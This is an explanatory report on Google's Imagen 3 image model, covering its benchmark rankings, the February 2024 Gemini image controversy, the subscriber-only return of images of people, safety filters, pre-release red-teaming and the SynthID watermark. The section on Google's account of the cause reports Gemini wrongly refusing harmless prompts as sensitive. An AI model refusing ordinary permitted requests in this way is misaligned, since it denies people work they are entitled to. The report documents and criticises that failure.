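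Google also generated images for 30,000 captions from MSCOCO, a public collection of captioned photographs. It used three further measures of how far the generated images, as a group, differed from the real photographs, with lower scores being better.

| Model | FID | FD-Dino | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 13.2 | 185.6 | 0.898 |
| Imagen 3 | 17.2 | 213.9 | 0.854 |
| DALL·E 3 | 20.1 | 284.4 | 0.894 |

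SDXL beat Imagen 3 on two of the three, even though it came last in overall preference on every prompt set. The formula for FID helps to explain how this could happen. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and FID compares the averages and the spread of those numbers in the two collections:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2\,(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

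Here $\mu$ is the average, $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers vary together, and $r$ and $g$ stand for real and generated pictures. $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. If each picture had only one number, the formula would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, if the real pictures had an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones had an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 3, the result would be 1 + 1 = 2.

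FID therefore rises whenever a model's pictures, as a group, differ from ordinary photographs, even if people like the difference. Google said it had deliberately made Imagen 3's pictures more vivid and stylised than the MSCOCO photographs, which raised its FID. Google also observed that natural colours and textures improve a model's FID, but that the measure does not detect distorted shapes.

This explanation is plausible, and Otani and colleagues had already found that the usual automatic measures did not match human perception of generated images. But it applies only to FID. SDXL also came first on FD-Dino, which uses a newer network and which Google described as favouring the content of a picture. Google gave no separate reason for that result. It emphasised CMMD, the only measure on which Imagen 3 came first, though by a small margin.

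### The December 2024 version

In December 2024 Google released an improved version, Imagen 3-002, and renamed the original Imagen 3-001. Google ran a new human study with five more competitors: Recraft V3, Ideogram v2, FLUX1.1 [pro], Amazon's Nova Canvas and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. This time it used only GenAI-Bench, the prompt set on which the original had done best.

Imagen 3-002 came first on all three questions. It scored 1,115 for overall preference, ahead of Recraft V3 at 1,078 and Ideogram v2 at 1,059. The original Imagen 3 came fourth at 1,053. Raters preferred the new version to the original 58.8% of the time.

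The original Imagen 3's score on GenAI-Bench fell from 1,098 in August to 1,053 after stronger models joined the comparison. Elo scores are relative, so the drop does not mean that its pictures got worse. Midjourney v6 is a clearer example of how opponents affect a score. In December it scored 38 points below the original Imagen 3 for visual quality, which should mean losing about 55% of their direct comparisons, but it won 51.3% of them. Its score was lower because it had done badly against other models, including Imagen 3-002.

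Google had also stopped comparing every pair of models. It first compared each new model with the original Imagen 3, and then compared each model with the four ranked just above it and the four just below. This required fewer ratings but made each model's score depend more on which models it was compared with.

### Was Imagen 3 really in the lead?

Google had an interest in the result, so outside tests are the best check on its conclusions. It ran the study, chose the prompt sets and tested its own model in its best configuration. But it also hid the models' names from raters and published the results in which Imagen 3 lost to Midjourney v6.

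Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a public ranking of image models. *Image Generators in the Arena* explained that visitors see a prompt and two pictures from randomly chosen models, then pick the picture that better reflects the prompt. Midjourney v6 ranked first in the early version it described, before Imagen 3 was added.

Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* for September 2026 still listed the December version of Imagen 3. The table compares the leaderboard's scores with those from Google's December study. The two columns use different scales, so only the order and the gaps within each column are meaningful.

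| Model | Artificial Analysis, September 2026 | Google, December 2024, overall preference |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3-002 | 915 | 1,115 |
| FLUX1.1 [pro] | 890 | 1,043 |
| Ideogram v2 | 883 | 1,059 |
| Midjourney v6 | 874 | 982 |
| Recraft V3 | 868 | 1,078 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 839 | 1,001 |
| DALL·E 3 | 776 | 997 |
| SDXL | 677 | 817 |

Imagen 3-002 is first in both columns. No model released before 2025 scored higher on the independent list, which is good evidence that the December version was among the best of its time. The columns rank the other models differently. Visitors to Artificial Analysis liked Midjourney v6 more and Recraft V3 less than Google's raters did.

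The evidence is weaker for the version Google had when it completed the Gemini rollout in October, because Artificial Analysis did not list it separately. Google's raters put it 62 points below Imagen 3-002. If the same gap applied in the independent ranking, the original would have scored about 853, behind Midjourney v6, Ideogram v2 and FLUX1.1 [pro], all of which were out by October 2024. This estimate is rough because the voters and prompts were different, but it suggests that Gemini users may have received a very good model but not the best one available.

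Google's first study also left out some recent rival models. Midjourney had released version 6.1 in July 2024, and Black Forest Labs released the first FLUX models in August, the month in which Google published its results. *Google Imagen 3 Raises the Bar* said at the time that the two companies' benchmarks were difficult to compare. Using the older Midjourney model probably did not give Imagen 3 an advantage, though, because Artificial Analysis scored version 6.1 lower than version 6.

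A test by a competitor, the Chinese company ByteDance, matched Google's finding that Imagen 3 was better at following instructions than at making the most attractive picture. *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes how experts judged ByteDance's own model and several others on 377 prompts. They found Imagen 3 competent at following prompts and drawing plausible structures but weaker on aesthetics. ByteDance had as much reason as Google to favour its own model, which came out ahead on prompt-following and structure.

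None of these tests measured the Gemini app, which may have run a different configuration of the model, so the rankings are only a rough guide to the images ordinary users got.

### Where image models stand in late 2026

Imagen 3-002 ranked 89th of 165 models in Artificial Analysis' September 2026 ranking. OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, released that month (Willison, 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*), ranked first with 1,195 points, 280 more than Imagen 3-002. By the standard Elo formula, that gap means people would prefer Imagen 3-002's picture to Sunburst's about one time in six.

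Google's best entry was Nano Banana 2, one of the Gemini image models that replaced Imagen, in sixth place with 1,124 points. Quality like Imagen 3's had also become much cheaper. Artificial Analysis listed Imagen 3-002 at $40 per thousand images and P-Image-Ideogram on its lowest setting, which had practically the same score, at $3.

Scores from different dates are not comparable, even within this one ranking. Artificial Analysis gave GPT Image 2 a score of 1,339 in June 2026 and 1,171 in September. A drop that large probably reflects a change in the scale. FLUX.2 [dev] has a score of exactly 1,000 with no margin of error in the September list, so the company appears to have fixed it as the reference point.

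Arena, another site that ranks models by people's votes, has similar results. It also ranks models by type of prompt, using the same method as its main ranking. For art prompts, Arena (2026) placed Imagen 3-002 72nd of 88 models on 29 November, ten places above DALL·E 3. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst was first with 1,422 points, four ahead of the newer GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst. In another Arena text-to-image ranking, dated 21 November, the newer model was one point ahead of the older one, and Imagen 3-002 was again 72nd, of 87 models.

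Earlier in the year, Google's Nano Banana 2 led Arena's main text-to-image ranking with 1,280 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with 1,248, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*. In late November, the highest-placed Google model, Nano Banana 2.1, was 13th in Arena's art ranking and eighth in the ranking dated 21 November.

*Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) describes a test in which 13 production professionals compared leading models for Everypixel, a company that offers its own image generator. The top models made fewer of the mistakes that separated good models from bad in 2024, such as broken anatomy, garbled text and wrong numbers of objects, and the professionals' choice depended more on the job. GPT Image 2 ranked above real photographs overall, but its advantage in direct comparisons with them was not statistically clear.

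## Why images of people were limited to subscribers

Google limited images of people to subscribers as a cautious first step after the Gemini app failed badly at generating them in February 2024. It never explained why subscribers got the feature back first. The restriction also gave people a reason to subscribe. Free users had been able to generate images of people for three weeks that February, and they began to regain the ability in late February 2025.

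### The February 2024 failure

Google's chatbot gained image generation on 1 February 2024, using Imagen 2. About three weeks later, users were sharing its pictures of historical figures on X because the figures had the wrong race or sex. AP's *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity* (2024) described pictures of a Black woman as a US founding father, and of Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. Other posts showed a woman as pope and people of colour as Vikings.

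AP could not verify the prompts behind the pictures. The prompts matter because a picture of a Black Viking is not an error if the user asked for one. But Jack Krawczyk, a Google product executive, acknowledged inaccuracies in some historical pictures and promised further tuning, according to Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race*.

A broader complaint was that Gemini avoided white people. Fox Business' *Google to pause Gemini image generation after AI refuses to show images* reported that Gemini showed pictures celebrating the achievements of Black people but was "hesitant" to do the same for white people. That test may not have involved image generation, because the results included real people such as Maya Angelou and Barack Obama, and Gemini could also display existing pictures from Google Search. Popular Science could not reproduce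 the wider pattern, and some journalists found that Gemini refused requests for Black people too. There is strong evidence that Gemini produced false historical pictures, but weaker evidence that it consistently refused to draw white people.

On Wednesday 21 February, Google admitted that Gemini was "missing the mark", according to Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024). On Thursday it suspended images of people. It promised an improved version "soon" in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity*. MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* (2024) reported that chief executive Sundar Pichai, in a memo to staff on 27 February, had pledged a relaunch within weeks. The full text of the memo, as printed in Albergotti's *Google CEO calls AI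 tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (2024), gives no date for the relaunch, which took six months.

Some reports got the suspension wrong. A Tom's Guide headline that October said Gemini could "finally make images again", which was misleading because it could still draw dragons and landscapes during the suspension. The Decoder wrote that Google had withdrawn the earlier version because people were using it to make images of Black people in Nazi uniforms. That blames users, but the complaint, which Google's explanation supports, was that Gemini had made such pictures without being asked.

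### Google's account of the cause

On 23 February, Google published an explanation by Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who ran its search engine and other businesses. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) describes two separate failures.

Raghavan explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because Gemini had users all over the world, and someone asking for football players or a person walking a dog might not want everyone in the pictures to have the same ethnicity. The first failure was that Google had not made exceptions for prompts that "should clearly not show a range". A prompt for German soldiers in 1943 needed such an exception because the date and the army already determine much about who should appear.

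The second problem was excessive caution. Over time, Gemini had begun to misclassify harmless prompts as sensitive and refuse them. Raghavan gave two examples of requests that should always work, a Black teacher in a classroom and a white veterinarian with a dog, but no example of a prompt that Gemini had wrongly refused.

AP ran its own tests that Friday and found that Gemini would not make images about the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square. Google had turned off images of people the day before, which could explain why Gemini would not draw a protest. In one case, though, the chatbot mentioned the risk of misinformation and trivialising sensitive topics, which sounds more like the caution Raghavan described.

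Google had good reason to want variety. Image models tend to reproduce the many stereotypes in the pictures they learn from. Brookings, a US think tank, cited a 2023 Bloomberg analysis in which Stable Diffusion depicted chief executives as white men and rarely showed women as doctors, lawyers or judges. Google had also been embarrassed before, when its Photos app labelled Black people as gorillas.

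Raghavan did not explain how the tuning worked. *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*, in the newsletter Platformer, attributed the failure to Gemini rewriting users' prompts. Under this explanation, a language model might change "a football player" to "a South Asian woman playing football" before passing the prompt to the image model. That change is unobjectionable, but the same addition to "a German soldier in 1943" produces a false picture. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* also called rewriting likely, based on the kinds of pictures Gemini made, but noted that nobody outside Google knew for certain.

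If prompt rewriting was the cause, a better image model would not have fixed the problem. Imagen 3 followed prompts more closely than Imagen 2, so it would have drawn a badly rewritten prompt more faithfully. Albergotti also blamed the software guardrails around the model rather than the model itself. Rewriting is a less convincing explanation for the refusals, although Platformer blamed it for those too. A rewritten prompt normally still produces a picture, and Raghavan treated the refusals as a separate failure.

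### The criticism and Google's reply

The loudest criticism came from the political right. Several critics, including the New York Post, called Google "woke", Axios reported. Elon Musk described the mistakes as "racist and anti-civilizational". Musk had an interest in the matter because he owned both X, where much of the outrage began, and a competing AI company. Ben Thompson made a more careful version of the argument in Stratechery, his newsletter on the technology business. He understood why Google was sensitive about bias in imaginary scenes, but many of the pictures were about actual history, and he compared them to the falsified records in George Orwell's *1984*. He thought the underlying problem was Google's timidity.

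Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team, argued in Time that Google had applied too little AI ethics. A basic task in that field is to list the foreseeable uses of a product, including harmful ones, and plan for each. Historical pictures were an obvious use, but Google had treated every request the same way, which worked for some prompts and failed absurdly for others. Mitchell guessed that the employees best at anticipating such uses had too little power.

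Google had fired Mitchell after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, so Mitchell was not a neutral observer either. But Mitchell's argument closely matches Raghavan's account. Raghavan had admitted that the tuning did not account for cases where variety was wrong, and Mitchell explained why Google should have foreseen them.

Platformer argued that technology companies should loosen their chatbots' guardrails, because efforts to avoid public-relations crises were making people trust the products less. Sourojit Ghosh, a University of Washington researcher who studied bias in image generators, wanted Google to meet a higher standard. Raghavan had written that he could not promise Gemini would never again make embarrassing or offensive pictures. Ghosh told AP that this was disappointing from a company with so much data, and that accurate or inoffensive results should be "a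 fairly low bar".

Gilliard (2024), in *The Deeper Problem With Google's Racially Diverse Nazis*, asked whether there was a right way for Google's AI to make fake pictures of Nazis. Fixing Gemini's accuracy would have made some of its pictures more useful for deception. Almost nobody would take a picture of a racially diverse Wehrmacht for a real photograph, but a convincing picture of white soldiers in the right uniforms could more easily pass as historical evidence.

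Google accepted most of the factual criticism but denied that the errors were intentional. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any group or to create historically inaccurate pictures. Pichai's memo called the results "completely unacceptable" and promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company had "definitely messed up", mostly because it had not tested thoroughly, as reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*.

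The denial of intent is believable, since Google had no obvious reason to want Gemini to draw Black Nazis. Albergotti also concluded that nobody at the company had set out to produce such pictures. But the denial does not fully answer Thompson, who criticized the culture that made Google tune so hard in one direction and not check the results. Brin's explanation leaves the same question open. A few historical prompts would have exposed the problem, so either nobody tried them or nobody acted on the results.

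### What Google allowed again in August

When Google announced Imagen 3 for the Gemini app on 28 August 2024, it brought back images of people as an "early access version" for paying customers, in English first. Google wrote that it had prepared by making technical improvements, improving its evaluation sets, setting clear product principles and running red-teaming exercises, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It did not say which changes addressed which of the February failures.

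Some things stayed off limits for everyone, including subscribers:

- photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals
- depictions of minors
- excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes

Google had already tuned the February version to avoid depicting real people, so the ban on them was not a response to the historical pictures. Other companies' experience showed the risk of allowing such images. Microsoft, for example, had recently had to change its Designer tool after people used it to make fake pornographic images of Taylor Swift and other celebrities.

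Google's wording ruled out images of minors in any style, but it ruled out identifiable people only in photorealistic images, which seems to allow a cartoon of a politician. Gemini may have been stricter in practice. Tom's Guide wrote in October that even subscribers could not get images of real people, with no exception for cartoons.

The rules also avoided part of the February problem without solving it. Gemini should have refused to make a photorealistic George Washington of any race, because he would be an identifiable individual. The rules still allowed unnamed soldiers and Vikings, so Google needed Imagen 3 to depict them better than Imagen 2 had.

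### How varied Imagen 3's people were

Before release, Google ran two tests of how Imagen 3 depicted people and published the results in its technical report. Both tests compared Imagen 3 with Imagen 2, the model behind the February pictures. Software classified the people in each picture by perceived gender, perceived age and skin tone, which it rated on the Monk scale from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

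Imagen 3's developers ran the first test, using generic prompts for pictures of people. They measured the overall mix of people and how often every picture for a prompt fell into the same category, a result *Imagen 3* calls "homogeneous outputs".

| First test | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with only one perceived gender | 50.00% | 15.48% |
| Prompts with only one skin-tone group | 25.89% | 19.66% |
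| Prompts with only one age group | 36.16% | 25.94% |
| Perceived masculine | 67.3% | 62.5% |
| Skin tones 1–3 | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Skin tones 4–6 | 21.9% | 18.1% |
| Skin tones 7–8 | 8.1% | 16.7% |
| Skin tones 9–10 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Perceived age 30 or under | 55.6% | 58.2% |

The first three rows are needed because an overall average can hide stereotypes. For example, a model might draw every nurse as a woman and every mechanic as a man. If the test has equal numbers of nurse and mechanic prompts, half of the people are women and the average looks perfect. But every prompt gives only one gender, so the homogeneity score is 100%.

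By this measure, gender diversity improved greatly. Imagen 2 drew only men or only women for half of the prompts, and Imagen 3 did so for fewer than one in six. The gains were smaller for skin tone and age, and the overall mix of ages moved slightly further from an even split.

The homogeneity scores have no fixed meaning outside this comparison, because they depend on how many pictures Google made for each prompt, which it did not publish. Suppose that each picture has the same independent chance $p$ of showing a man. The chance that all $n$ pictures for a prompt show one gender is then:

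$$P = p^n + (1-p)^n$$

With Imagen 3's overall share of 62.5% and four pictures per prompt, this gives 0.153 + 0.020, or about 17%. With eight pictures, it gives about 2%. The same model can therefore look varied or uniform depending on the number of pictures. The comparison between Imagen 2 and Imagen 3 is still fair if Google made the same number of pictures per prompt with both.

A separate team ran the second test to help Google decide whether to release the model. The test used 100 generated pictures for each of 140 professions, or 14,000 per model.

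| Second test | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Skin tones 1–3 | 71% | 59% |
| Skin tones 4–6 | 24% | 27% |
| Skin tones 7–8 | 5% | 13% |
| Skin tones 9–10 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Perceived feminine, where the software was confident | 30% | 36% |
| Perceived under 35, among feminine faces | 94% | 86% |
| Perceived under 35, among masculine faces | 64% | 60% |

Imagen 3's images were more varied here too, but they still skewed towards light skin and male faces. The two darkest skin tones appeared in about three pictures in a thousand. Among people shown at work, 86% of feminine faces looked under 35, compared with 60% of masculine ones. This gap of 26 percentage points was only slightly smaller than Imagen 2's 30.

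These results are good evidence that Google reduced stereotypes in its image model. Google compared them with results from its older model, not with employment figures, so they do not show that the pictures matched the real workforce. Software also classified the people in the pictures by appearance, so its errors could affect the numbers for both models.

Imagen 2 did badly in Google's tests, drawing mostly light-skinned people, and mostly men. This is surprising because Gemini, which used the model, had just been inserting people of colour where they did not belong. The results probably differed because Google tested the image model on its own, while Gemini added the February tuning on top. That fits the theory about rewritten prompts, though Google did not confirm it.

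### Why variety could conflict with accuracy

An image model has to fill in whatever a prompt leaves open. "A judge" could be anyone, and a model that always draws an elderly white man repeats a stereotype. Varying the people shown improves those pictures, but it can produce false ones when the prompt leaves much less open, as with "a judge from the 18th century", an example that Axios used.

A score for variety cannot distinguish these cases. If a model draws four German soldiers from 1943 with four different ethnicities, its pictures would score well on the measure used in the first test. Google avoided this problem by using only generic prompts in that test. As a result, the fall from 50.00% to 15.48% does not measure historical accuracy, and a model could achieve it while still drawing Nazi soldiers as Black.

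Google's stated aim for Imagen 3 was variety "within the requirements of a user prompt". This is sensible, but the system has to infer requirements that the user may not have written down. A request for a pope can imply a man without saying so, but a user writing a novel might want a female pope. Mitchell suggested that a system should first try to identify what the user wants, including whether the request is historical, ambiguous or malicious. Google did not say whether Gemini did anything like this by August.

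In its release tests, Google checked directly for the February failure. Staff looked for pictures that did not match a group named in the prompt or implied by history or culture. *Imagen 3* reports in one sentence that the model behaved as users would expect. It does not give example prompts, the number of prompts tried or a failure rate.

The number of prompts matters a great deal in a test like this. If testers try $n$ independent prompts and see no failures, the highest failure rate $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with that result, at the usual 95% level, comes from:

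$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test of 100 historical prompts found no errors, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 3,000 prompts, the limit would be about 0.1%. In an app used around the world, that difference could mean a great many false pictures. The check shows that Google knew what to look for and did not find an obvious repeat of February's errors, but it is impossible to tell how rare the mistakes had become without knowing the number of prompts.

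Red teamers also tried to make the model produce historical inaccuracies and harmful stereotypes. Google used their findings to improve the model before release, but did not publish how often these attempts succeeded.

All these tests were also limited to Imagen 3 itself. If Gemini's handling of prompts caused the February pictures, the most relevant test would have sent historical prompts through the whole app. Google said it ran safety evaluations on products that used its models, but it published no results for Gemini. Its August post said only that not every image would be perfect.

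### When free users got images of people

Free accounts began to get images of people in the last week of February 2025. Li reported the change the week after Google opened document uploads to free users on 20 February. The feature worked on only some of the free accounts that 9to5Google checked, all of which were set to US English. By 13 March, 9to5Google's *Gemini Deep Research and Gems go free, 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental upgraded* said that images of people had come to everyone "last month".

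Google does not seem to have announced when all free users could generate images of people. Google's *Release Notes* for the Gemini app list an improved version of Imagen 3 on 3 February 2025 and document uploads on 20 February, but nothing from February to mid-March about free users and images of people. It is therefore unclear when the change was complete, although its start is well established. Some free users, especially those outside the United States or using languages other than English, may have waited until March or later.

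Google was more open about its business products. On 7 February, Google (2025) announced that Workspace customers with access to Gemini could generate people in the side panels of Gmail, Docs, Sheets, Slides and Drive, and in its video tool, Vids. This too was in English only. Li reports in *Imagen 3 in Gemini for Gmail, Workspace can now generate people* that only the Gemini app was still to come, with a target of 1 March. Suitebriar's *Google Workspace Updates Weekly Recap* (2025), a copy of Google's update for 28 February, lists the Workspace rollout as complete.

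The 1 March target fits when free accounts began to get the feature, but it came from an announcement for Workspace customers. It probably referred to employees using the Gemini app through work accounts, so it does not show when all private users had the feature.

### Why paying users came first

Google said it was bringing back images of people gradually so that it could keep improving the feature with feedback from early users. In October, it said it was expanding access for Workspace customers as it continued "to build Gemini responsibly". These are reasons to begin with a small group, but they do not explain why Google chose paying subscribers. It could have chosen a sample of free users or opened a waitlist, as it had for Imagen 3 in ImageFX.

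Windows Central complained that Google had put its better pictures behind a $20-a-month subscription, and PetaPixel called the restriction the "one catch" in the free rollout. Both publications objected to the effect on users, but neither had evidence of Google's motive.

Google's wording gives some support to a commercial explanation. When free users asked for an image of a person, Google told them that the feature was in early access and invited them to subscribe to get "new Gemini features". In its October release notes, Google said that subscribers could "unlock the added capability" of generating images of people, which presented the feature as a benefit and did not warn that it was unfinished or risky.

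According to the release notes, Google also gave several other features to subscribers first and to free users some months later, including features that had caused no comparable scandal.

| Feature | Subscribers | Free users |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading documents | 14 May 2024 | 20 February 2025 |
| Custom chatbots (Gems) | 28 August 2024 | 13 March 2025 |
| Images of people | Announced 28 August 2024; in the release notes from 9 October | From late February 2025 |
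| Remembering a user's interests | 19 November 2024 | 13 March 2025 |
| Deep Research, which writes long reports | 11 December 2024 | 13 March 2025 |

Google limited images of people to subscribers for about six months, which was shorter than for document uploads and about as long as for custom chatbots. These dates are not evidence that Google kept the feature from free users for longer because of the February pause.

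Office workers could generate images of people only if their employer had bought the Gemini add-on. Risk alone does not easily explain this rule either, because administrators could control access to the app with or without the add-on.

Google most likely had both motives. The February failure explains why images of people disappeared for six months and returned in stages, beginning in English. Subscribers got access first because Google usually offers them new features before other users.

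## Safety filters and the SynthID watermark

In the Gemini app, Google set rules on what Imagen 3 could draw, checked users' requests and the resulting images, and hid a watermark called SynthID in the images. Google published the rules and later explained the watermark in detail, but it revealed little about the two checks. It also tested the model for harmful output before release and reported that Imagen 3 did at least as well as Imagen 2, but gave no failure rates.

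### The rules

Imagen 3 was subject to the same content policy as Google's other generative models. According to Google's technical report, *Imagen 3*, the policy covered child sexual abuse, other sexually explicit material, hateful or harassing content, and gory or violent scenes.

Google considered two kinds of harm. The first was deliberate misuse, such as making pictures for disinformation, fraud or hate. The second was unintended harm, where an innocent prompt produces a stereotyped picture, a sexualised picture of women or girls, or a disturbing image. A model that follows prompts closely is less likely to cause the second kind of harm but more useful to someone planning a fraud.

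The Gemini app's rules were stricter than the model's policy in some respects. The app banned images of minors, which excluded a picture of a child's birthday party, though the model's policy did not rule one out. The app's rule on violence seems looser, because Google banned only excessive violence, so an ordinary battle painting was presumably acceptable.

Google also pointed out that a model that refused every request would break no rules but would be useless. It developed Imagen 3 to follow prompts as fully as possible and relied heavily on further protections, including filters, that it added when it put the model into products.

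### Checking the request and the picture

Checking a prompt can stop a harmful image before the model generates it. Gemini refused some prompts, including free users' requests for images of people. The app must have been judging prompts by February 2024, when Google admitted that Gemini was wrongly treating harmless ones as sensitive. Google did not say whether the language model or a separate filter made these judgments.

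There is less evidence about checks on the finished picture. Google had described in general terms a safety check on every draft response in the Gemini app. In the technical report, it mentioned "production filtering" to protect privacy, reduce misinformation and limit harmful output, but did not say whether these filters examined prompts, pictures or both.

| Step | What Google documented for the Gemini app | What it documented for the model or the API |
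|---|---|---|
| Content policy | No photorealistic identifiable people, no minors, no excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes | The broader policy for all its generative models |
| Check on the request | Refusals, but not how the app decided on them | "Production filtering", with no details |
| Check on the finished picture | A general safety check on draft responses | "Production filtering", with no details |
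| Watermark | SynthID | SynthID |

An image model can draw something harmful that nobody asked for, so checking the request alone is not enough. Checking the text and the picture separately can also fail. Google gave the example of a model responding to the prompt "image of a pig" with a picture of a person from a marginalised group. The prompt and the picture are each harmless alone, but together they are a dehumanising insult.

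If a request for pigs produced a picture of people, a text filter would pass the prompt and an image filter would pass the picture. Stricter filters would not solve the problem, because they would have to block requests for pigs or pictures of people. Google therefore used a multimodal classifier, software that examines the text and the picture together. It said the classifier gave Imagen 3's developers quick feedback during testing. A live product needs the same kind of check, but Google did not say that the Gemini app had one.

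### Testing before release

Google tested Imagen 3 in four ways. Development evaluations helped the model's developers improve it. A separate team ran assurance evaluations, which helped Google decide whether to release it. Red teamers tried to make it fail, and outside experts ran their own tests.

The development evaluations automatically checked images for violence, hate, explicit sexual content and unnecessary sexualisation of people. Imagen 3 produced such content about as often as Imagen 2, or less often. Google ran these tests with its recommended safety filters on, so the results reflect the model and the filters together. They may not apply to the Gemini app if it used different filters.

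The assurance team tested Imagen 3 on data that Google had kept out of the model's training and found fewer total violations than with Imagen 2. Each policy area either improved or changed by less than the margin of error.

Google published only these comparisons with Imagen 2, not the violation rates for either model. If violations had halved, for instance, they could have fallen from 10% of test prompts to 5%, or from 0.2% to 0.1%. Google also did not publish how often Imagen 3 and its filters refused harmless prompts. Stricter filters usually reduce violations but refuse more harmless prompts, so a drop in violations is hard to interpret without the rate of wrongful refusals.

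The assurance team also looked for dangerous capabilities. Google's list included self-replication and the use of software tools, though neither seems very relevant to a model that only makes pictures. The specific tests covered four risks:

- fraud and scams
- social engineering, or tricking people into giving away information or access
- fooling image-recognition systems
- hiding messages inside pictures

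Testers tried to produce fake login pages, phishing alerts, false credentials, malicious QR codes and signatures, among other things. Google found "no evidence of dangerous capabilities" compared with what criminals could already do using open-source image generators or an image search. Imagen 3 may still have been able to draw a fake login page, but Google did not think the model would give a fraudster a significant new advantage. This is a reasonable standard for one more image model, but it becomes easier to meet as other companies release better ones.

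Red teaming continued throughout development, and Google used the new attack methods it uncovered to improve its other tests. The technical report is inconsistent about who took part. The main text mentions specialist internal teams and "recruited participants", while the model card at the end describes the recruits as internal too, which would mean Google's red team included no outsiders.

The external testers came from universities, civil society and companies. Google chose them for their knowledge of subjects such as risks to society and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It paid them, but they designed their own tests and wrote their own reports. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, made experts available to discuss their methods and findings. Google did not name the testers or publish their findings, so outsiders cannot use their work to check Google's conclusions.

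Before launch, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the test results and decided whether to release the model.

### How SynthID marks a picture

SynthID was about a year old when Imagen 3 came to Gemini. Google DeepMind announced the watermark on 29 August 2023 as a trial for some Vertex AI customers using Imagen, according to PPC Land, a digital marketing news site. Google also used it for Imagen 2.

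*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), published a year after the Gemini rollout, gives the fullest explanation of the image watermark. It describes two neural networks, an encoder that adds the mark and a decoder that checks for it. Google expected to use several versions of the encoder over the years, so the one that marked Gemini's images in October 2024 may have differed in detail from the one described.

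The encoder takes a finished picture and returns a copy with slightly different pixel values. It might change one pixel's red value from 142 to 143. A single change like this is invisible and means nothing, but the decoder is trained to detect the pattern that many such changes make. The pattern depends on the picture, which makes it harder to copy a mark from one image to another.

Google DeepMind trained the two networks to solve this problem:

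$$\min_{f,\,g}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\ell\bigl(g(\tau(f(x))),\,+1\bigr) + \ell\bigl(g(\tau(x)),\,-1\bigr)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x, f(x)) \le \delta$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $f$ is the encoder and $g$ is the decoder. $\tau$ is a random everyday change, such as resizing or compression, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises the networks for missing a mark (+1), and the second for finding one that isn't there (−1). The condition on the right keeps $d$, the visible difference between the original and the marked copy, below a limit $\delta$. A higher limit would make the mark easier to detect but also easier to see.

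Google added the SynthID watermark after Imagen 3 generated each picture so that one system could cover all its image models, including future ones. It could have added the mark during generation, which some methods do without any loss of quality. Adding it afterwards also helps Google identify pictures from models it has retired. Gowal and colleagues wrote that Google must still be able to detect marks already in circulation, so the decoder should continue to recognise Imagen 3's pictures.

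To test whether people could see the watermark, team members compared marked and unmarked copies side by side. The goal was for them to identify the marked copy only about half the time, as they would by guessing. Outside raters checked single pictures for visible flaws. For each watermarking method, Google DeepMind collected 5,000 ratings of marked pictures and 5,000 of unmarked ones, using 1,000 images made by Imagen. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partner companies, added fewer visible flaws than any rival method.

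Pictures with little detail, such as simple logos, sparse drawings and images of nearly one colour, are the hardest to watermark invisibly. Google can choose not to watermark some of these, such as those of nearly one colour.

The watermark can also carry a message, called a payload, which can help identify where a picture came from. SynthID-O can store 136 bits, each a 0 or a 1. In tests with everyday changes, the decoder read 99.59% of individual bits correctly. If errors were independent, the chance of reading the whole message correctly would be:

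$$0.9959^{136} \approx 0.57$$

The real figure is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in badly damaged pictures. Even so, reading the full message is harder than detecting a watermark, and SynthID treats these as separate tasks.

### How the detector decides

The decoder gives each picture a score, and a higher score means that a mark is more likely. Google then has to decide how high a score must be to count. The method that Gowal and colleagues preferred compares the score with those of reference pictures known to have no mark:

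$$p = \frac{1 + m}{n + 1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of unmarked reference pictures, and $m$ is how many of them scored at least as high as the new picture. If four of 9,999 reference pictures scored at least that high, $p$ is 5 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0005. A detector that reports a mark only when $p$ is 0.001 or less would count this picture as marked, and it should wrongly flag no more than about 0.1% of unmarked pictures.

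The detector can make a similar comparison with marked reference pictures. If the new score is plausible for both marked and unmarked pictures, the detector can decline to answer. The Gemini app's checking tool can also return an inconclusive result. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* explains that this may happen if a picture is very simple or if someone used AI for only a small edit.

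### Everyday changes and deliberate attacks

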